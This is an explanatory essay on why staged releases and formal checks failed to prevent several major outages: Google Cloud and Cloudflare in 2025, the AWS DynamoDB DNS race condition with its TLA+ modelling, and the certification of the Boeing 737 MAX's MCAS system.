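Google did release the faulty code in stages. Its Service Control program checks whether each request to Google Cloud, which rents out computing, is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check and installed it region by region without trouble. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the faulty part of the code never ran during this rollout because no policy yet called for the new check.

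On 12 June a quota policy that triggered the new code entered the database with some fields accidentally left blank. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so in each region Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first, but in some of the largest, all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google could have avoided the overload by making each copy wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because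 the system for publishing incident notices was also down.

Google believes it would have caught the problem in its test environment if it had put the new check behind a feature flag and turned it on gradually. This is only partly convincing, because the benefit depends on timing. A flag would have limited the damage if Google had still been turning the check on when the blank policy arrived. But if the rollout had finished a day earlier without anyone testing a blank field, the outage would have been the same. Google's other promise, to distribute worldwide data gradually and check it along the way, deals more directly with what happened.

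### Cloudflare's two outages

In November 2025 Cloudflare was changing the permissions on a database in stages, but the effects still reached its whole network. A query to this database produced a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, according to the company's report on the outage of 18 November (Cloudflare, 2025). The detector is a machine-learning model that classifies website visitors as people or automated programs, and the file listed the features for the model to use. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine because the operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

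After the permission change, the query returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software responded by stopping with an error. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, but going from 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the count, and the report doesn't explain the difference.)

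The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so for a while the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally failed too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. Although Cloudflare changed the database in stages, any one part of it could still supply a file to the entire network.

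On 5 December Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's security filter needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, using the staged system. They then noticed an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

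Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for the "kill switch", which disables a filtering rule that is causing problems. But nobody had ever used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule as instructed and then looked for its results, which did not exist. In its report on this second outage, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the error had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who used both the older software and a particular set of security rules, and they accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Releasing the change first to customers on the newer software would not have revealed the error.

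The outage lasted only 25 minutes because the system that spread the bad setting in seconds could spread the correction just as quickly. Speed is therefore useful for rollback, provided the rollback returns the system to a state in which it has run before. Turning off the testing tool put the software into a state that nobody had tried, although it looked like a return to something simpler.

### Whether settings need the same care as code

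Sheehy and Reed begin with an engineer who marked a change "Minor change, no review needed" shortly before it caused a major outage. They call it "complete nonsense" that engineers can worry less about changes to configuration (settings) than about changes to code, a claim they say they have often heard. Both kinds of change alter what the system does, so both can break it.

| Outage | Released in stages | Sent everywhere at once | How long the defect was hidden |
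|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Sensor code | Detection rule | Nearly five months |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota-checking code | Policy with blank fields | Two weeks |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | List of features for the bot detector | Not stated |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Larger inspection limit | Order to turn off a testing tool | Many years |

These outages support Sheehy and Reed, because in each one a setting or data file triggered a defect in code that had been running for some time. Releasing the code in stages could not have revealed the defect, because the trigger arrived later, and it went to all the machines at once. But the outages don't show that settings are generally more dangerous than code, because staged releases have presumably stopped many code faults that never made the news.

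Settings differ from code in ways that affect how to check them. A setting often has a limited range of allowed values, so a program can check it more completely than new code, though CrowdStrike's validator shows that such a check can miss errors if the definition it relies on is wrong. Customers also change settings constantly. When a Cloudflare customer adds a security rule, it reaches 90% of servers within seconds, and someone blocking an attacker would not want to wait for a staged rollout. Releasing the rule this quickly is usually tolerable because it should affect only that customer's traffic. Sheehy and Reed accept that the methods may differ, but they object to giving a change less care just because someone has labelled it configuration.

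Their other principles are mostly about what people should know before and after a change. An organisation should publish how it makes changes and record the reason, test results and rollout of each one, so that people who don't know the system can investigate an outage. The published description should persuade sceptical colleagues that the precautions are adequate, so it is a modest kind of safety case. The team should also write down what each testing tool cannot check. If the team can't release a change in stages, it should put more effort into testing and monitoring.

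Sheehy and Reed also recommend choosing a time when a failure would do least harm and people are available to respond. Both the CrowdStrike update and Cloudflare's December change went out on a Friday, when many companies avoid releasing changes. Sheehy and Reed don't want a blind ban on Friday releases, though. Waiting until Monday would have left Cloudflare's customers exposed to the React flaw over the weekend.

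### When a security update can't wait

The best argument against staged releases is that attackers can strike before a release reaches every machine. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among the flaws CrowdStrike saw exploited and for which working attack code was public, attackers used 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes. CrowdStrike has an interest in such figures because it sells fast protection, and the figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited.

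Suppose an update has a chance q of breaking every machine it reaches, and delaying it gives attackers an extra chance a of breaking into any given waiting machine. If a break-in is c times as bad as a crash, it is worth waiting for the results from a first group of machines when q is greater than a × c. For example, if one update in 5,000 is disastrous and a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the delay is worthwhile when it lets attackers into fewer than one waiting machine in 50,000. A ten-minute wait will often meet that condition, but a two-week wait during an active attack probably won't. The calculation assumes that the first group would reveal the fault, which is true of a bad update like CrowdStrike's but not of a defect like Microsoft's.

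Sheehy and Reed argue that a gradual rollout can still be quick if the team can tell quickly whether a change is working and can easily reverse it. In their view, a team that needs to just wait has a weakness in its monitoring. That is right for faults that appear soon after installation, but no monitoring can detect a fault that appears only on payday until payday comes. A fast rollout therefore gives up some chance of catching such faults in return for earlier protection.

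Companies also tend to overestimate how often they need to send a change everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's update was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods, not to stop an attack already under way. Google's change concerned quotas, Cloudflare's November file was a routine refresh, and the tool that Cloudflare turned off in December had no effect on customers. All four changes could have waited ten minutes. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

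CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive new rules. A hospital could send them to office computers before the machines in its wards, although any machine that waits is unprotected for longer. Cloudflare updates the least critical parts of its network faster and more often than the most critical parts. This puts more of the risk on customers who don't pay. They may also be a poor test of features that only paying customers use.

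A company can also make quick updates less risky by limiting the harm a bad one can do. Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good settings if it can't read the new ones. Engineers decide in advance whether a program with no good settings available should "fail open" and let traffic through unchecked, or "fail closed" and block it. Failing open makes sense for a bot detector, since most website owners would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away. But if a program that checks passwords failed open, anyone could get in. An attacker who knew that a filter failed open might also try to make it fail.

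### Evidence from 2026

Cloudflare promised to put settings through the same staged process as code by the end of March 2026, and in May it announced that it had finished. The new system, Snapstone, packages a settings change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal settings changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do. It also uses AI to check code against a set of engineering rules, including one against the kind of error handling that failed in November. It says these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages from being accepted.

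Cloudflare's reforms caused an outage before they were complete. On 20 February 2026 the company mistakenly withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own blocks of addresses to its network, making their services unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, attribute this to a change in how the company managed those addresses, made as part of the reform programme. Engineers had been trying to automate the removal of address blocks, and *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure. According to Cyber Security News, the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25% of customer-owned blocks. It lasted much longer than the December outage but affected a narrower set of customers.

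Cloudflare reports that in an earlier incident, on 22 January, an error in an automated routing policy leaked routes from one router in Miami. Both incidents happened before the company announced that its reforms were complete, so we can't judge from them whether Snapstone works.

A quiet period since then would also be weak evidence. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Seven months without another would rule out only a rate above about five a year, by the 3/T bound. A count of bad settings Snapstone had caught and reversed would be much better evidence, because it would show the system working on real faults.

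Google's latest major incident is also a poor test of its 2025 promises, because it began with a power cut. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre serving its London region lost electricity on 20 October, while one of its two main supply lines was disconnected for repairs. The backup generators did not start, because their controllers measured voltage on the wrong side of an open circuit breaker and registered the disconnected line as a working supply. A standby controller failed in the same way because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors as the main one.

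## Amazon's October 2025 outage and the checking of designs by computer

Tests and staged rollouts can reveal a fault only if its trigger occurs while they are running. In model checking, a computer instead explores every reachable state of a simplified model of a system, looking for a forbidden one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has used the method since 2011 and is one of its best-known industrial users. Nevertheless, on 20 October 2025 its data centres in northern Virginia had an outage of more than 14 hours, which began with the kind of fault that model checking is good at finding.

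### Two payments and eleven states

Suppose a customer of the bank with the £10,000 daily limit sends two payments of £6,000 at the same moment, and a different server handles each. A server works in two steps. It first checks whether the payment would take the day's total above £10,000, and approves or refuses it. If it approves, it then sends the money and adds the amount to the total.

A *state* is everything the model records at one moment, here the day's total and whether each payment is waiting, approved, paid or refused. A *step* leads from one state to another. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state, here that the total never exceeds £10,000. The model checker starts with both payments waiting and a total of zero. It tries every step that could come next, then every step that could follow those, and keeps a list of the states it has reached so that it explores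 each only once. It stops when it finds a state that breaks the invariant or when it has no new states left to explore.

This model has 11 reachable states. In one of them, both payments have gone through and the total is £12,000. The checker reports the steps that lead there: the first server checks, the second server checks, the first pays, the second pays. Both checks were correct when the servers made them, but the second was out of date by the time its server acted on it. This is a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which events occur.

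A tester could run the real program thousands of times without seeing the fault, because the two checks would have to fall within a few milliseconds of each other. The checker finds it immediately because it tries every order, however unlikely. It also saves work by examining each state only once. Ten processes of two steps each can interleave in about 2.4 quadrillion ways, but ten payments that are each waiting, approved, paid or refused can be in at most 4^10 states, or about a million.

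The checker's result is reliable only if the model accurately describes the real system, though. If the engineer writes checking and paying as a single step, the model has five states, all of them safe. The checker then reports no error, even though the real servers can still send £12,000.

### Ten faults in Amazon's designs

Amazon's engineers wrote their early models in TLA+, a language based on set theory and logic that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed. Newcombe and colleagues' *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes the first big success, with the database service DynamoDB. Tim Rath, who designed how it copies data between data centres, had already written informal proofs, run long stress tests, and tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks, and the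 checker found a sequence of events that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the problem.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the article, lists the results for six components.

| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
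| S3 file storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 faults, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 file storage: moving data in the background | 645 | 1 fault, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: copying data and tracking group membership | 939 | 3 faults, some needing 35 steps |
| EBS virtual disks: volume management | 102 | 3 faults |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a fault |
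| Lock manager: copying data and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 fault, and support for a bold optimisation |

In total, about 3,000 lines of modelling revealed ten faults in the original designs. The fault that the fifth model missed was a failure of *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. An invariant can't express this, because it can specify only that something bad never happens. The engineers had not set the checker to test liveness, so it did not detect the fault.

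The models also helped engineers check changes. AWS engineers constantly have to ask "Is this change safe?" about systems that customers are using. When Rath later designed a way to move data between data centres, he added it to his existing model, and the checker found a subtle fault in his first attempt. Another engineer modelled an algorithm with a known fault that had surfaced only after months of testing. The checker found the fault in seconds, then found that the same failure could still happen in a different way with the fix that the team had designed and reviewed.

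Newcombe and colleagues acknowledged two limits of checking designs by computer, both of which mattered in the 2025 outage. Engineers usually asked how they could know that the code matched the checked design, and the answer was "we do not know". Newcombe and colleagues also knew of no practical way to predict prolonged slowdowns, in which delays make programs repeat their requests and the repeated requests cause more delays.

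### Simulation, fuzzing and deliberate failures

A decade after that article, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* described what AWS had added. Many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming, so AWS also adopted P, a language for describing a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P to remove several design faults from a change that made every read return the latest data. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that compares the logs of a running system with its P model and reports any behaviour that does not fit the model. This addresses the first of the two limits, but PObserve can check only events that have already happened.

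Other methods test the real code under conditions that rarely arise on their own. In deterministic simulation, engineers run a system of many machines inside a single simulator that controls the timing, the order of messages and every other source of randomness, so they can, for example, delay one machine for as long as they like. Fuzzing feeds a program many randomly generated inputs. It mostly finds crashes unless engineers have a trusted source of correct answers to check the output against. When AWS built a version of its Aurora database that splits data across machines, it generated random data and queries and compared the answers with those of the unsplit version.

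Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, such as stopping a server or pausing a disk, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Amazon's online shop ran 733 of these experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Brooker and Desai justify this testing by citing a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, who traced 92% of the catastrophic failures they examined to incorrectly handled errors that were not themselves fatal. Programs seldom run their error-handling code, so its faults stay hidden for longer. For a few security-critical programs, AWS also proves properties of the code itself.

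### How DynamoDB lost its address

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. In each region, hundreds of load balancers share out DynamoDB's incoming requests, and AWS keeps adjusting the addresses that DNS gives out as equipment fails or capacity grows. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the automatic system that does this. A program called the Planner writes plans that specify which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should receive. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that one can carry on if the others fail.

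Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, and waits whenever another Enactor is updating the same one. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it just applied, so that old plans don't pile up.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk that Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published as an automatic transcript. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, and waited after each attempt, so it fell further behind than the designers had ever considered. With Howard's invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

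1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, and starts work. It keeps having to wait for locks.
2. The Planner writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 145, checks it, and quickly applies it to every address.
4. Enactor B begins its clean-up, looking for plans much older than 145.
5. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and applies plan 110, replacing plan 145.
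6. Enactor B deletes plan 110 because it is so old. DNS now has no server addresses for DynamoDB in the region.

This breaks the invariant that no Enactor ever deletes the plan in use. As with the two payments, a check that was right at step 1 was wrong by step 5. The locks did not help because Enactor A had made its check before it got the lock.

The Enactors run continuously, so the next plan should have repaired the damage almost at once. But each update had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, in case an operator needed to roll back, and there was no longer a plan to point to. DNS accepts either all of an update or none of it, so every later update failed and people had to repair the records themselves. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback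 pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable.

Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing this order of events. It is much less rare across a whole company. Suppose the three Enactors compete for a lock once a minute and each is equally likely to win. Any one of them would lose 35 times in a row about once in eight years, so a week of testing would almost certainly miss it. But with three Enactors in each of 30 regions, it would happen to one of the 90 about once a month. (The outage itself was much rarer, because the late update also had to coincide with a clean-up.)

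### Why recovery took most of a day

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 06:48 UTC. Howard's team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, which was the broken part, and the records had long random names that tired people found hard to tell apart. The team restored the address at 09:25. Some customers had to wait until 09:40 because their computers had stored the empty answer and kept using it.

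The original fault was therefore over in less than three hours, but AWS puts the end of the disruption at 21:20. The main reason was EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Existing machines kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones. EC2's management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these leases ran out, and EC2 won't start a new machine on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to set up that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue.

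An example with invented numbers shows how such a program can get stuck. Suppose it handles 100 requests a second in order of arrival, each request expires after four minutes, and 60,000 arrive together. It completes 24,000 before the other 36,000 expire. The servers then send new requests, which join the queue behind the expired ones. If the program spends as long on an expired request as on a live one, it needs six minutes to clear the expired ones, and by then the new requests have expired too. It stays busy but never sets up another lease. If it had taken the original requests in three batches of 20,000, it would have finished in ten minutes.

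AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After several other attempts, engineers restricted incoming work at 11:14 and began restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were restored by 12:28. By then another system had a backlog of network settings to send out, so until 17:36 many new machines started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers put some of these machines into service too early. The machines failed health checks, and the load balancers repeatedly removed and restored capacity until engineers turned off the automatic response at 16:36. A few customers of Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had to wait until 11:05 the next day for the service to recover.

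Brooker and Desai call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger is gone. They consider such failures one of the biggest causes of cloud outages. They say AWS increasingly studies them by simulating loads and delays, though the tools are still at an early stage. Model checking could have prevented this outage by finding the race. But a model of the DNS logic would not have included EC2's queues, and another long interruption to DynamoDB could have caused the same collapse. AWS promised to fix the race, test the lease program's recovery, and limit incoming work according to queue length.

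### Reproducing the race in a model checker

Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025) used AWS's public summary to build a small model with one Planner and two Enactors, described in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. The model checker, Spin, reported a violation after storing 23,201 states. In the sequence it reported, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts deleting old plans, the slower one applies plan 3, and the faster one then deletes plan 3. Younas removed the violation by making each Enactor run the critical statements as one uninterruptible step.

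In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), Murat Demirbas asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one step, so the race could not occur in it. Demirbas noticed because he knew there was a race to find. When he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found the race. Treating the work as one step is the same mistake as combining checking and paying in the bank's model, and it is dangerous because a model that is too coarse passes the check just as a correct one does.

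Both models confirm that the published sequence can cause the failure. They are weaker evidence that AWS would have found it in advance, because both men knew how the failure had happened when they chose what to include, and Younas admits he had the benefit of hindsight. The models also leave out the rollback pointer. To discover that the system could not repair itself, an engineer would have needed to include the pointer and require that DNS eventually return to a working plan, which is a liveness property.

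### What AWS had not modelled

AWS had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB, but Howard said that it had none of this system. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Amazon DynamoDB* that engineers specified the core replication protocol in TLA+ and checked new features that affected it. In the TLA+ mailing list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), someone asked why the method had not prevented the outage. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho replied that using TLA+ in DynamoDB doesn't mean checking everything with it. He thought that nobody saw a danger in checking and then updating DNS records because it had worked for so long.

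In 2015 AWS managers encouraged teams to write models and set aside time for the work, but someone still had to decide which components to model. It made sense to begin with replication, because a fault there can destroy data permanently, whereas a DNS fault makes the data unreachable for a time. But engineers choose what to model by judging what might go wrong, and model checking is most useful where that judgement fails. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, describes a similar case at Intel, where a fault reached finished chips because engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that a piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

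Modelling the Enactors when AWS first designed them would not have been enough either. After the outage, engineers wrote a TLA+ model with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had departed from that design and introduced the race. A certificate for the original design would have been accurate, but by October 2025 it would no longer have described the running system. AWS would have had to update the model with every relevant change, even those that seemed too minor to matter.

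AI may reduce the work of comparing a model with the code. Howard's team gave Amazon Q the model and the code that was running on the day of the outage, and asked where they differed. Some of the differences it reported were deliberate simplifications in the model, such as a fixed list of plans where the real system keeps producing new ones, but others had led to the race condition. The engineers fixed the code, repeated the comparison, and deployed the fix in every region by 28 October. Surfing Complexity expresses the hope that AI will make it much easier to keep models consistent with code.

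Amazon Q's comparison of the code with the model seems the most promising part, though it does not prove that the two match. People had to sort the important differences from the harmless ones, and Amazon Q could have missed others. When the team asked it to search the logs for the origin of the outage, it picked out an event at 06:49:33, which was an effect of a failure that had begun at 06:48. This still showed the engineers where to look.

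### Counting the failures that did not happen

Defenders of model checking can fairly reply that one outage in an unmodelled component is weak evidence against the method, and should be weighed against the failures the method has prevented. Rath's 35-step fault could have lost customers' data, and he was convinced that more testing and review would not have found it. Finding ten design faults was also worth the effort, since most of the models took only a few weeks each to learn and write. Two engineers separately modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same fault, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one gifted modeller.

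It is much harder to say how many outages this prevented. Some of the ten faults might never have been triggered, or might have caused only brief trouble. The engineers who reported them also wanted colleagues to adopt the method, and they published no failure rates for similar components that had no models. Brooker and Desai report excellent returns but give no such comparison either, and the figure of 733 fault-injection experiments doesn't show how many found anything.

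Intel's experience comes closer to a comparison of outcomes. According to *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a new processor design that engineers had checked this way had the fewest faults per line of hardware code, even though one might expect new designs to have more. This is encouraging, but it is only one design, and its team may have been unusually careful in other ways.

Public records of outages can't settle the matter. AWS promises a public summary after failures with broad and significant effects on customers, but these summaries leave out smaller failures and problems engineers caught in time. A fair test would compare failure rates between components of similar complexity with and without up-to-date models, including components that never failed. Even that comparison could make model checking look less effective than it is, because engineers tend to model the components they consider most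 dangerous.

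## The Boeing 737 MAX: certifying a changed aircraft

Amazon's engineers could decide for themselves which parts of a system to recheck after a change, but an aircraft maker has to agree on those parts with a regulator, which in the United States is the FAA. The FAA's process has helped to make airliners very safe, but in March 2017 the agency approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Late in the aircraft's development, Boeing had made one flight-control function much more powerful, and that function played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

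### Which parts must meet current standards

Every airliner design needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety standards. Those standards keep getting stricter, so the FAA needs a way to handle changes to designs it approved decades ago. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), a mostly industry group that advises the FAA, explains that the agency's changed product rule sorts these changes by size. If a change is so extensive that nearly the whole design must be re-examined, the maker must apply for a new type certificate, and the entire aircraft must meet current standards. Otherwise the maker can amend the old certificate. The parts changed or affected must then normally meet current standards, while the rest keep their old approval. Exceptions apply even to changed parts, for example where meeting a new standard would be impractical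 or add little safety. Nuclear and medical regulators also sort changes by how much scrutiny they need.

The rule makes sense because a part that has flown safely for decades comes with evidence that no new part can match. It also lets airlines get a better engine without waiting for a new aircraft design.

Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was under pressure in 2011 from a more efficient Airbus aircraft and believed it had no time to design a new one, so it put larger engines on the 737. FAA staff never doubted that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign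 regulators, concludes that Boeing and the FAA correctly followed the rule for deciding this.

The specialists thought the rule itself had a gap. It covers a change and the areas affected by the change, but not the areas that affect the change. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Because the sensors hadn't changed, they kept their old approval. But a new function on the MAX depended on them. A false reading would have set off misleading warnings on the older aircraft, but on the MAX it could also make the new function push the nose down.

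### How rare a failure has to be

The maker also has to list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effects. The class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation needed |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or clearly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
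| Hazardous | Large loss of control or safety margin, perhaps some deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on this sensor alone is acceptable if a false reading would cause a major failure, but 10,000 times too unreliable if it would cause a catastrophic one. If the system compares two sensors and acts only when they agree, both would have to go wrong in the same hour, which would happen about once in 10 billion hours if they failed independently. Putting a failure in the wrong severity class can therefore lead engineers to the wrong design, even if they calculate every probability correctly.

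A fault's class often depends on how the pilots respond. If the tail starts moving by itself, a pilot who corrects it at once may have only a minor problem, while one who doesn't may lose the aircraft. FAA guidance let makers assume that pilots would respond appropriately. For test flights, it usually allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and makers seem to have used the same four seconds as a design assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times, and traced the three-second figure back to guidance from 1968. It pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming, whereas an airline pilot isn't expecting one. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer delays, even for faults they expected.

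### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

The FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking and make findings on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and later handed over more, including safety documents for the function that contributed to the crashes.

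Most aviation regulators delegate in this way, with good reason, since the people who design an aircraft know it best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. But it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, and internal procedures that discouraged them from taking problems directly to FAA engineers. The arrangement was meant to combine Boeing's knowledge with the FAA's independence, but the FAA's engineers knew too little about this function to challenge the people at Boeing who understood it.

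### How MCAS grew

The new engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, and at a high angle of attack they tended to push the nose up further. If the angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed it to make the controls feel as the regulations required in tight turns at high speed.

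Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover those conditions. The stabiliser has less effect at lower speeds, so Boeing raised the limit on a single MCAS command from 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees.

Raising the limit on an MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the assumption about pilots' reaction times more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a 0.6-degree command took about two seconds and a 2.5-degree command took more than nine. With the larger limit, a pilot who responded after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who responded after ten would have to correct all 2.5.

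MCAS could also repeat the command. It read only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their switches and the sensor's reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Boeing reasoned that several false commands were no worse than one because the crew would fully correct each one. But if the crew reversed only two degrees each time, the stabiliser would end up half a degree further nose-down after every cycle.

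Boeing's engineers and test pilots knew about the enlargement, and so did the FAA's flight-test staff. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers, and the staff who decided what training pilots needed, said they did not know about it. They could not have learned of it from the documents Boeing sent for certification. Boeing redid some of its analysis after the change, but did not redo important parts.

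| Check | What Boeing did after enlarging MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pilots' assessment of the danger in a simulator | Repeated it and kept the same severity class |
| System safety assessment | Left it at the version with only high-speed values |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Left it alone, because it already included a catastrophic sensor failure |
| Preliminary safety assessment for the FAA | Did not add the low-speed function |
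| Tests of how crews would cope with MCAS | Designed none, before or after the change |

Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures included a case in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic, so the analysts saw no need to revise the analysis when MCAS was added. But MCAS had made a false reading from just one sensor, which was more likely than the combination, much more dangerous.

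The simulator tests had a similar weakness. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as major, partly because pilots in its simulator could handle one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the FAA, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing ran these tests by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the alarms that a bad sensor would also set off.

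In less usual flight conditions, Boeing classed the same failure as hazardous, which meant a target probability of one in 10 million. It met this target partly by assuming a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system's own failure probability only had to be one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

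### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with the left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain turned off the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew and the same fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew corrected each movement until the last few, which they corrected only partly. All 189 people aboard died.

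The FAA responded by telling pilots to turn off the motor if this happened and leave it off. In December it estimated in one analysis that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew apparently turned off the stabiliser motor as instructed, but the stabiliser was already well out of position. Turning it by hand gets harder as speed increases, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. Just before the crash, the motor was apparently working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people aboard died. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the stabiliser wheel by hand,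 so a pilot practising in it would have found this emergency easier than it was.

The MAX fleet had made roughly half a million flights by then, or about a million flight hours if each flight lasted two hours. MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading on three of those flights, or about once in 330,000 hours. By that rough count, the failure was rarer than a "major" failure was required to be. Boeing's bigger mistake was to classify it as major, a category for failures that pilots could be expected to survive.

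### What investigators found and Boeing disputed

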